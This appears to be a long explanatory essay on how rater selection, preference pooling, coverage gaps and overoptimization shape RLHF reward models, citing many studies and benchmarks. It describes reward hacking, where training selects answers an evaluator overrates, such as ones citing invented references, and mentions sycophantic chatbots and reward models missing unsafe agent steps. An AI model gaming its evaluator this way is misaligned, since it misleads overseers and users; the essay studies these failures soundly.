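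On the evidence account, raters know something that the developer doesn't. If it is a fact about the world, such as how widowed people usually fare in care homes, a few well-informed raters could be enough. Coyne thinks their experience should still vary, because outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt someone. A person who gave up a job to nurse a parent, for example, may notice a drawback of answer B that a doctor overlooks. If the developer instead wants to know about opinion, such as how many users would find answer A cold, a small pool of similar people is a poor sample, because their views may differ from those of users as a whole.

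On the authority account, the raters' choice counts because of who they are, and nobody has to show that A is correct. A random, representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", decides for everyone. An unrepresentative pool has no authority to decide, however thoughtful its members are. Even a representative pool probably lacks that authority unless the developer has agreed to follow its decisions.

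| Account | Whom to hire for the care-home question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who usually agree with the company's staff | Compare them with the staff's own choices | Majority vote, since a dissenter has probably misread the company's wishes |
| Evidence about facts | Nurses, social workers, people who have cared for a parent | See whether the raters agree with one another | Majority vote, if informed people are right more often than wrong |
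| Evidence about opinion | A sample that mirrors the users | Not by agreement, because users disagree too | Keep the percentages, since the split is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement, and the company can't remove dissenters | By a rule that the losing side can accept as fair |

InstructGPT fits the extension account, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened for raters who agreed with them. Coyne places Anthropic's HH project closer to the evidence account, because its raters decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

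If a company removes raters who disagree with its staff and then tells the public that its chatbot reflects human values, it still decides how the chatbot should behave while appearing to have left that decision to others.

Coyne advises developers to assign different questions to different groups. Staff can settle the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge can judge the dose of a medicine, a sample of the community can say what is offensive, and a representative body can decide how to handle political controversy. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, as with the care home, the developer can either decide for itself or hand the decision to representatives. If it decides for itself, a small pool of raters is adequate, but they would only be passing on the company's judgment. Whether that judgment suits ChatGPT's 1.2 billion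 weekly users remains an open question.

### New raters from the same vendors

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had not learned from almost as accurately (69.6%) as the preferences of raters they had learned from (72.4%). A separate group of raters who had not been screened and supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

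This is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. But we can learn little from it about users, because all these people came from the same vendors, and those in the accuracy test had also passed the same screening. The training raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

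A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a sharp disagreement. Suppose a new group shares the training raters' tastes on most comparisons and has opposite tastes on the rest. A model that is right 72.4% of the time where tastes match will be right 27.6% of the time where they are opposite. Opposite tastes on about 6% of comparisons would lower its overall accuracy to 69.6%. Nothing suggests that InstructGPT's raters divided in this way, but the accuracy figure alone could not show whether they had. If the 6% were all questions about family and religion, members of the new group could find the system's answers on those subjects consistently wrong.

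### How much people differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a collection of conversations about values. Participants first rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people rated them near the top. Matching people's values averaged only 54, and answers varied widely. A small pool of raters may therefore represent nearly everyone in wanting fluent, true answers, but far fewer people in wanting answers that take a particular view of family duty.

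The participants then talked to 21 models about subjects they chose and scored the replies. Some happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Even when the question was the same, people differed over which replies they liked.

Kirk and colleagues used these scores to simulate what happens when a few people choose for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited the others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the whole sample less well. Models picked by groups of 100 men also suited the whole sample less well than those picked by mixed groups of 100.

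Groups of 100 white people made choices that suited the whole sample better on average than the choices of representative groups did, but suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among four, compared with 25% by chance. Differences in style do not seem to explain much of this disagreement, since features such as length, formatting and refusals accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Still, the simulated groups chose among finished models from 2023 whose replies had a 50-word limit, and nobody trained a model on their choices. All the participants spoke English and found the work through the same website, so the true range of opinion is probably wider.

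Zhang and colleagues measured that range more directly in the survey behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset. They questioned 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, one reply leaned towards traditional values or security, another towards secular values or self-expression, and a third was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model.

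In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced replies, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction. The models' mostly secular and self-expressive replies in English matched only 41% of people's scores. The researchers chose replies that differed in values, so the survey shows how people divide when given such a choice, not how often such a choice arises in ordinary requests.

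People differ so much within each country that a few raters from every country would not be enough to represent them. A developer with only American raters could find much of the variety within the United States if it looked for it. It would also need several people to judge the same answers. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts, so a researcher can see whether people disagree about a particular question, which is impossible with one rater per prompt.

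Some of the differences follow social groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives 27% more than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, so the actual scores would differ by less.

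### Whose opinions reward models favor

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each model's scores for the options into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. Some models matched people much better than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar for all seven. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

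*EVALUESTEER* (2025), by contrast, found that the reward models it tested preferred answers with secular and self-expressive values, including liberal positions on abortion and less emphasis on obedience.

The two studies tested different models, but the way Elle measured closeness may also explain part of the conflict. A reward model that scored every option about equally would look closest to the most evenly divided group, even if it didn't lean towards that group's views, and furthest from groups whose members mostly agree. Groups with more extreme political views did rank low in Elle's results, which fits this explanation. *EVALUESTEER* measured which answers the models preferred, which is closer to what matters in training.

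Neither study shows that the raters were responsible. A reward model also keeps some of the leanings of the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same human choices. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

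Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on different amounts of data. The gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed as the number of comparisons grew, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the other two at that point. These experiments used small models and one-word answers, so the size of the effect in a large chatbot is uncertain. But they suggest that even a perfectly representative pool of raters would not guarantee a representative reward model, particularly when a project has only tens of thousands of comparisons.

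### What pooling does to a 60–40 split

In a hypothetical case, a developer has solved all these problems. It has a representative pool of 100 raters who make no mistakes, and a reward model with no bias of its own. For 60 of the raters, answer A to the care-home question is slightly better than answer B, by 1 unit. The other 40 find A hurtful, and for them it is 5 units worse than B.

Sixty per cent of the comparisons favor A, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A a higher score by

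ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average effect on people's welfare has the opposite sign:

(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4

Each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Training then magnifies the majority's preference. For example, 60% of people might prefer answer A while 40% badly want answer B. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best policy writes A about 58 times as often as B, so the 40% would hardly ever see the answer they wanted.

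Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but that the reward model can't see, including who the rater is. They give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which leaves most users with slightly less to read but may mean that a poorer student misses the chance to go to college.

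If raters' comparisons are unlimited and spread evenly over all possible pairs of answers, a reward model trained on them provably ranks the answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

This rule can produce odd results. For example, we could add an answer C, which tells the user that only a selfish person would consider a care home. The 60 people who prefer A rank C last, and the other 40 rank B first, C second and A last.

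| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer A to B and nobody likes C best. Adding a bad answer to the comparisons changed the winner. In this example the change raises average welfare, but with different numbers it could lower it. The developer may not know that its choice of answers to compare affected the result.

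Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport. A contractor paid by the hour probably has little reason to do so, but a political campaign might if its supporters rate a public chatbot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons rank answers by average welfare if people's differences amount to the same sort of random scatter around every answer. That may describe tastes in sentence length fairly well, but it doesn't fit an answer that many people mildly like and a few find painful. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, however many it has.

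Indecisive raters can sometimes make the reward model more accurate. The calculation above assumed that the 60 always choose A. But someone who gains only 1 unit may not care much, and under the Bradley-Terry formula would choose A about 73% of the time. The 40 have a strong preference and would almost always choose B. Only 44% of all comparisons would then favor A, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. A would score higher only if the 60 chose it more than about 83% of the time.

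Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this effect can help. They measure a training method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any policy could reach to the average welfare the method achieves. If people with the strongest possible preference follow it 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average welfare for some populations.

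The worst case for RLHF with a limit on KL divergence is much worse, and it grows exponentially as people's choices become more decisive. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, has the best guarantee that any method can offer. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, rather than maximizing a score. These results describe the least favourable populations and don't estimate how well today's chatbots serve their users, but they show that the training method can matter as much as the choice of raters.

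Developers could also ask raters how strongly they feel. PRISM used a scale for this reason, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than choices are. Two people who feel equally strongly may give scores of 90 and 60, and anyone who wants more influence can mark 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since the people who feel most strongly don't always have the most at stake.

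### Hiring a more representative pool

Hiring more raters and choosing them better lowers the chance of missing a minority view altogether, and Kirk and colleagues' simulation suggests that larger groups make fewer bad choices for everyone. But even when a minority has its full share of the ratings, a single pooled score can go against it every time. The 40 people who lost out over the care home belonged to a perfectly representative pool.

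The InstructGPT researchers suggested that a developer might give extra weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Someone then has to decide which groups get extra weight, on which subjects, and how much. If the developer's staff decide, they regain much of the power.

It is also unclear whom the pool should represent. A sample of users would leave out people like the widowed mother, who may never have used a chatbot but is affected by its answers. Sampling the public would include them but give less weight to the people who read the answers.

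Better sampling works best when the developer also records how raters disagreed. Ali and colleagues report that training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority verdicts. Part of that gain may come from having more data, since the 1,761 replies received 5,475 toxicity ratings and a majority vote leaves at most one verdict per reply.

An evaluator can also learn to predict how opinion splits. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained AI judges to estimate what share of people would prefer each answer. With a fixed budget of about 50,000 judgments, collecting one for each of 50,000 pairs worked better than collecting ten for each of 5,000, though the two sets were also used with different training methods, which may explain some of the difference. The "people" were characters played by Google's Gemini, so the results show that a judge can learn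 a spread of opinion, but not that it can learn the public's.

A forecast of a 60–40 split would be useful for the care-home question, because the policy could learn to ask the user what kind of help they want, or to set out both views, whenever the evaluator predicted a split. But the forecast would not show that the minority stood to lose five times as much as the majority stood to gain.

### Separate evaluators for groups or individuals

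If people want different things, a developer can train several reward models, each for a different part of the population, instead of looking for one answer that suits everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes proposals to do this. The developer can group raters by demographics or by similarities in their choices.

Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different demographic groups and found differences of 3 to 5 percentage points in the models' toxicity and emotional awareness. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for women or for conservatives would therefore misjudge what many people in that group prefer. It could also stereotype users. A daughter from a religious family who asks about care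 homes might get answer B because of her background, even though she came to the chatbot for a way out of the expectations that come with it.

Grouping people by their choices avoids this problem but needs many ratings from each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that grouping is hopeless when raters are anonymous and each may have made only one comparison. Keeping one reward model and instructing it to take a particular group's point of view would take fewer resources, but Elle found no evidence that such instructions overcome the model's existing biases.

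Personalization fits the evaluator to each user, but current reward models are not good at this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading models struggled to choose between two answers that were equally good in general and differed only in how well they met one user's needs.

Collecting enough data is another obstacle. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If every weekly ChatGPT user made as many, the total would be about 80 billion. Most users will never rate that much, so a practical system would have to learn most of its standards from a shared pool of ratings and make small adjustments for each person. For anyone who had told it little about themselves, the system would still judge answers by the shared standards.

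Kirk and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even with unlimited data. People's preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when someone wants a chatbot to act like a human companion despite evidence that this does harm. They can also conflict with other people's interests. A son leaning toward the cheapest care home for his mother may prefer a chatbot that agrees with him, and a perfectly personalized evaluator would reward it for doing so, even though his mother has no say in the ratings.

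Personalization therefore seems safest for choices that affect only the user, such as length, tone and how much to explain. There it would remove much of the need for raters to resemble users. Personalization is much harder to justify when the answer affects someone else.

### Asking the public to set the rules

Members of the public can also help write the rules instead of rating answers. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body selects the principles a chatbot should follow. The body is chosen because it is representative or has some other source of legitimacy. A language model then applies those principles to particular answers. Participants know they are deciding how the system should behave, while a contractor choosing between two notes may not know this.

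People can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. A public body might agree, for example, that a chatbot should respect different family traditions. Supporters of answer A could say that A respects these traditions by leaving the decision to the family, while supporters of answer B could say that A ignores a tradition that matters to them. The language model would have to apply one of these readings, and which one would depend partly on the text it learned from.

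Kirk and colleagues note that people deliberating in a group may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time. In a group, the 60 might learn how much the other 40 mind, which they could not learn from any number of separate comparisons. The most confident speakers might also sway the others.

A consultation has authority in Coyne's sense only if the developer accepts results it dislikes. A company that picks the questions, keeps a veto and publishes only the principles it adopted may still learn a lot about public opinion, but it has not given the public any power over the system.

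## Whether the evaluator judges unfamiliar requests correctly

A developer can't show even good raters most of what users will ask, so the fifth premise is that the learned evaluator judges unrated requests as the raters would have. This is easy to believe about a message to a flatmate if the raters compared versions of a note to a neighbour, but harder to believe about a letter of condolence in Burmese if every comparison was in English.

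A system's deployment distribution is the full range of requests and situations it meets in use. Coverage is how well the rated examples span that range and the answers the policy may write. (Training also produces new kinds of answer, which are discussed under the sixth premise.) One simple way to measure coverage is to divide a kind of request's share of use by its share of the ratings. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. If a developer used that data for a chatbot that received half its requests in other languages, the ratio for those requests would be at least 12.5 (50% / 4%), and mistakes on them would count that many times as heavily in use as in a test drawn from the ratings.

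A high ratio doesn't prove that the evaluator fails, because it may apply what it learned in English to French. But overall accuracy is a poor way to find out. Suppose an evaluator agrees with raters on 75% of common requests and can only guess on a slice that makes up 2% of use. Its average is

0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 50% = 74.5%

Suppose an evaluator judges 75% of comparisons correctly, except on an unfamiliar kind of request that makes up 2% of use. If it got half of those comparisons wrong, its overall accuracy would be 74.5%, and if it got three-quarters wrong, 74%. To tell 74.5% from 75% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 test comparisons drawn at random from use. Fifty comparisons on the unfamiliar requests would usually be enough, but only a developer who already suspected a problem there would collect them. At ChatGPT's 2025 rate of use, 2% of messages is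 52 million a day.

### From Reddit to news, and from English to French

The best early evidence that an evaluator can judge unfamiliar material comes from summarization. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model chose the same summary as a rater 66.5% of the time, and two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would, but always choosing the summary that more raters preferred could have matched a rater up to about 79% of the time.

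The researchers also checked what the reward model had learned. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it had also learned to favour length, a bias that can carry over to new subjects as easily as sound criteria can. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

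The policy trained on Reddit ratings also did well on news, where raters scored its summaries almost as highly as those of a model trained on human-written news summaries. That is a weak standard, since raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. News is also fairly similar to Reddit in this test, because the language and the task were the same.

InstructGPT had to generalize further, and the evidence that it did so is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues showed it writing a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece and explaining, not quite correctly, what a list does in a piece of code. It often replied in English to requests in other languages. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate what the model could do and did not measure how often it succeeded. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so InstructGPT's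 French came from the text it was first trained on. The examples show the policy's abilities but do not test whether the reward model could tell a graceful French story from a clumsy one. Raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

The same paper reports that InstructGPT, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, replied that there was no clear answer but that there were many theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepted the premise because the training data contained too few questions with false premises, though they did not test this by adding some. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the model said nobody could predict it accurately and listed possibilities. The raters had been told to reward humility about uncertain things, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect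 that the reward model therefore also favored hedging on a question with an obvious answer. More ratings of the same kind would not fix this, so the developer would need comparisons in which raters reject needless hedging.

### Comparisons that never vary a feature

Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a mathematical account of what such gaps do. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Take answers to a parent's question about a child's medicine, with two features:

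score = a × clarity + b × warning

Clarity is 1 if the answer is clear and 0 if it is not. Warning is 1 if the answer tells the parent when to call a doctor. The reward model has to learn a and b from comparisons.

Suppose that both answers in every rated pair contain the warning. The difference between their scores is then *a* times the difference in clarity, because *b* cancels. The predicted choices are the same whether *b* is 5, 0 or −5, so a million such comparisons would give a very precise estimate of *a* but no information about *b*. If instead the clear answer is always the one with the warning, we can estimate *a* + *b* from the comparisons, but not how much each contributes.

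Most real datasets fall in between. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons differ in the warning, only those 100 help estimate b. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of useful comparisons, so the error in b is about ten times what it would be if all 10,000 differed in the warning.

The coverage condition roughly requires the comparisons to vary enough in the features that matter to the best policy's answers, though they need not cover every feature an answer could have. Zhu and colleagues show that good coverage of the best answers is not always enough if the policy just maximizes the estimated score. The policy may choose a poor answer with a rare feature whose value the evaluator has overestimated by chance. To address this, they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the score, so that the policy gains little from a feature that raters have hardly compared.

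A large network does not add up two known features, and it may favour warnings even if it was trained on no comparisons about them. It would then be relying on the text it first learned from. The reward models favoured "Love" or "Freedom" depending on their starting model, which shows that this text is a poor substitute for the raters' judgment.

### Scores by category

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 evaluators on 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished prompts from real users. In five of the six categories, the evaluator had to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth category uses a more complicated score because its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

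The table compares the highest-scoring evaluator, a reward model that Skywork built on a small version of Meta's Llama, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as an AI judge.

| Category | How the researchers decided which answers were good | Skywork on Llama | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Exact instructions, such as avoiding a letter | Programs checked the constraint, and people reviewed the answers | 66.3% | 61.9% |
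| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Written criteria, then a check by hand | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | A rewritten prompt produced the bad answers | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Several correct answers | Check by hand | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The averages are less than five points apart, but the reward model is 18 points ahead on staying on topic and 12 behind on mathematics. Exact instructions were the hardest category for both. InstructGPT had also struggled with requests with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

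These figures are from 2025. Two groups have since tested the same Skywork reward model on less familiar material. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote criteria for each task, and a program or an AI model scored the answers. The researchers kept only the pairs on which a human checker agreed with the automatic score, which probably removed many close calls and made the test easier than ordinary legal work.

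In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on 1,171 pairs of records of an agent's work, including its use of tools. Three AI judges scored each record, and another AI check had to confirm which record in each pair was better. Two people audited 291 pairs and agreed well with each other, but the published audit figures don't show how often they agreed with the AI labels.

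| Test of the Skywork reward model built on Llama | Expected from guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (2025) | about 25% | 84.1% |
| Chinese legal tasks (2026) | 50% | 70.9% |
| Agent tasks (2026) | 50% | 65.9% |
| Safety, general requests (2025) | 25% | 96.7% |
| Safety, agent refusals (2026) | 50% | 53.9% |

The last two rows are the most worrying, because a developer who saw the first safety score would have had no reason to expect the second to be close to chance. The refusal test has only 51 pairs, so the true figure could easily be 60%, but five other reward models scored between 49% and 59% on the same pairs.

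The pairs suggest why safety judgments carry over so badly. In a chat, the evaluator usually has only the harmful request to read. An agent may complete many harmless steps before a harmful one, and Wang, Hu and colleagues found that evaluators often let the earlier good work outweigh the final violation. Evaluators also gave credit for using unnecessary tools and for repeating a call that had already failed. They often kept judging by the user's original request after the user had changed it.

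AI judges did better on some agent tasks, but not consistently. GPT-5 judged 84.8% of refusals correctly, but only 45.8% of the harder plans in long exchanges. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had the best average, at 70%.

In the legal test, the Skywork model's accuracy ranged from 64% on drafting documents to 76% on legal analysis. The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, ranged from 81% on understanding documents to 92% on legal knowledge. A version of the Skywork model built on the Chinese model Qwen reached 78.1%, although it had scored almost six points below the Llama version on general requests. Qwen was probably trained on more Chinese text. If so, this is another case of the starting model filling a gap in the ratings. Legal knowledge was not enough either, since LegalOne, a small model specialized in law, was right on 84% of the knowledge pairs but 55% of the drafting pairs.

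A high agreement rate can also make a judge seem better than it is on agent tasks. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) had experts check an AI judge's verdicts on 500 attempts by an agent at computer tasks. The judge agreed with the experts 90% of the time, but its F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected failures, was 77%. Most of the attempts had failed, and these figures, together with a second judge's results, imply that rejecting every attempt would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

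These tests compare the evaluator with the benchmark's labels, while the fifth premise is about what the developer's own raters would choose, so none of them measures it exactly. Gehrmann doubts the value of general benchmarks partly for this reason, since companies have different rules on matters such as which requests to refuse. A good score also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that their newer test tracks later performance better, but that training can still go badly if the reward model and the model being trained come from different model families. The categories are more useful for finding where an evaluator is weak than for predicting how good the finished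 chatbot will be.

### Other languages

M-RewardBench extends the first RewardBench to 22 languages besides English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps the same pairs of answers in every language, so researchers can see whether translation changes an evaluator's choice. *mR3* (2025) reported that reward models still did worse in other languages than in English. By May 2026, *CroCo* (2026) found that newer evaluators were beating the benchmark's original results. Performance in other languages has therefore improved, but that alone doesn't show that the gap with English has closed.

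A translated pair mainly tests whether an evaluator can recognise the same mistake in another language. Because the label comes from the English original, the pair doesn't test whether the evaluator can recognise a letter that only a Burmese reader would find clumsy. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that M-RewardBench includes no low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to learn from. The paper added Kazakh and Bengali in its own test, but neither benchmark includes Burmese.

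One part of M-RewardBench does use human judgments of writing in the target language. The evaluator has to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann reports that on the harder pairs, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time for translations into German and 80% for translations into Chinese. A much smaller tool from 2022, built to evaluate translations, scored 68% and 86%. This suggests that suitable training data can matter more than size, which is encouraging for a developer willing to collect ratings in each language.

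### Long conversations and vulnerable users

Most published comparisons involve short texts, but people return to the same conversation for weeks. *LongRM* (2025) built a test from long documents and questions with known answers, and many evaluators did worse as the text grew. In *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which includes long dialogues, most evaluators stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens. But beyond 32,000 tokens, many stopped giving consistent verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues also report a sharp drop beyond 32,000 tokens, but their longest single record was just under 30,000 tokens, so few of their pairs can have exceeded 32,000.

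The evaluator may lack the fact that determines whether an answer is safe for a vulnerable user. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and money advice from three leading chatbots. An AI judge scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person described in a professionally written profile. The advice scored about 5 for the generic user and about 3 for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and little support. Adding up to five facts about the person to the request narrowed the gap but did not close it.

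They did not check the judge against human ratings, so the two-point drop is only a rough indication. Still, a drop makes sense, and in Zhu and colleagues' terms it is a failure of coverage. If nothing in the rated examples distinguishes a user with savings from one in debt, the evaluator cannot learn how much that difference matters, however many comparisons it is trained on.

An AI judge can do well on sensitive conversations if experts tell it what to look for. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 conversations involving suicide or self-harm, each with a list of things a good reply should do. On a sample of 75, the majority verdict of three AI judges agreed with the clinicians more closely (0.73) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *AI Safety Training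 Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites similar figures, 0.81 and 0.77, for another mental health test.

These results are impressive, but a majority of three has less random error than one clinician. More importantly, the judges had a list written specifically for each conversation. The DistressBench lists contain about 6,900 items, and clinicians reworded nearly nine-tenths of a model's first draft. A new conversation has no such list, so the evaluator has to infer what a good reply would do.

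### Choosing what to rate next

In the medicine example, 100 of 10,000 comparisons differed in whether the answer included a warning. Halving the error in b requires 400 such comparisons. A developer could get the other 300 by collecting 30,000 more ordinary pairs, or by deliberately writing 300 pairs with and without the warning. Choosing cases well can therefore save a lot of money, if the developer knows which feature is missing.

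Developers can look for gaps by sending raters the pairs on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues tried this with mixed results. The models may disagree because a question divides people, as the one about the care home does, and more ratings won't settle that. Reward models with the same gap may also agree on a wrong answer with high confidence. Building them from different starting models should help, since those models have different biases on subjects the ratings don't cover.

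Another way is to have people search for requests that make the system fail. Ouyang and colleagues believed that such adversarial prompts could greatly reduce the errors about socks and pumpkins, but they didn't test the idea. Wang, Hu and colleagues took good records of agents' work and changed one thing in each, for instance by making the agent ignore an updated instruction. The original and the edited copy then differ in a single feature, as the coverage condition requires. But they found that forcing more examples of rare kinds of failure, especially unsafe compliance, tended to produce artificial pairs that an evaluator could sort by irrelevant clues.

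Extra data in a weak area doesn't always help. When Huang and colleagues trained reward models on legal comparisons, the gains were small and inconsistent. Giving the evaluator a correct answer for comparison worked better, raising Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8%. But a user with a new legal problem has no correct answer to supply.

The most direct way to match the ratings data to deployment is to rate what users actually ask. OpenAI does this in Project Lily, in which contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. According to Cox, the reviewers may read a whole conversation, including earlier messages that show what a user meant. Internal documents show that they train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Raters who see only invented prompts might miss both faults, which depend on how people talk to a chatbot.

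This coverage reduces users' privacy. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and most probably don't expect a stranger to read what they write. Someone who works with the prompts also doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through.

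Better filtering would protect users but might also remove details the rater needs. Whether advice is safe can depend on a person's debts, illness or isolation, which a careful filter should delete.

Random sampling will also miss rare situations. If one message in 100,000 is of a certain kind, ChatGPT would receive about 26,000 of them a day at its 2025 rate, but a random sample of 33,000 messages would have a 72% chance of containing none. To find them, the developer has to search users' conversations for signs of, say, suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, and then pay people to read the results. The conversations that would most improve coverage are often ones that users especially want to keep private.

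Researchers can get some of this material in gentler ways. The unpublished prompts in RewardBench 2 came from users who had agreed to share them, and clinicians wrote the crisis conversations in DistressBench for the purpose. But people who agree to share their chats may leave out the painful ones, and clinicians can only write the kinds of conversation they know to expect.

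## Whether the evaluator stays accurate when a model is trained to please it

The sixth premise can fail even on a request that raters have seen many times. Training shifts the policy toward answers that score well, including those that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them.

### Selecting for high scores also selects for errors

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question about sleep. Their true quality averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's score for each answer is its true quality plus an error that has the same average and standard deviation but is independent of quality. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer, a method called best-of-n sampling.

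With 100 answers to choose from, the top-scoring answer scores about 3.5 on average, but its true quality is about 1.8. The rest of the score is error. The evaluator is as accurate as before, and its errors still average 0 over many answers, but an answer is more likely to come first if the evaluator overrates it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average 0, then

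expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In the example the two variances are equal, so on average half of any score reflects true quality. Errors of this kind make selection less effective, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the evaluator has a worse kind of flaw. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites invented references, and the evaluator gives every such answer 10 points although its true quality is −3.

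| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's true quality, random errors only | Chance that at least one answer has invented references | Winner's average true quality with the added flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −1.1 |
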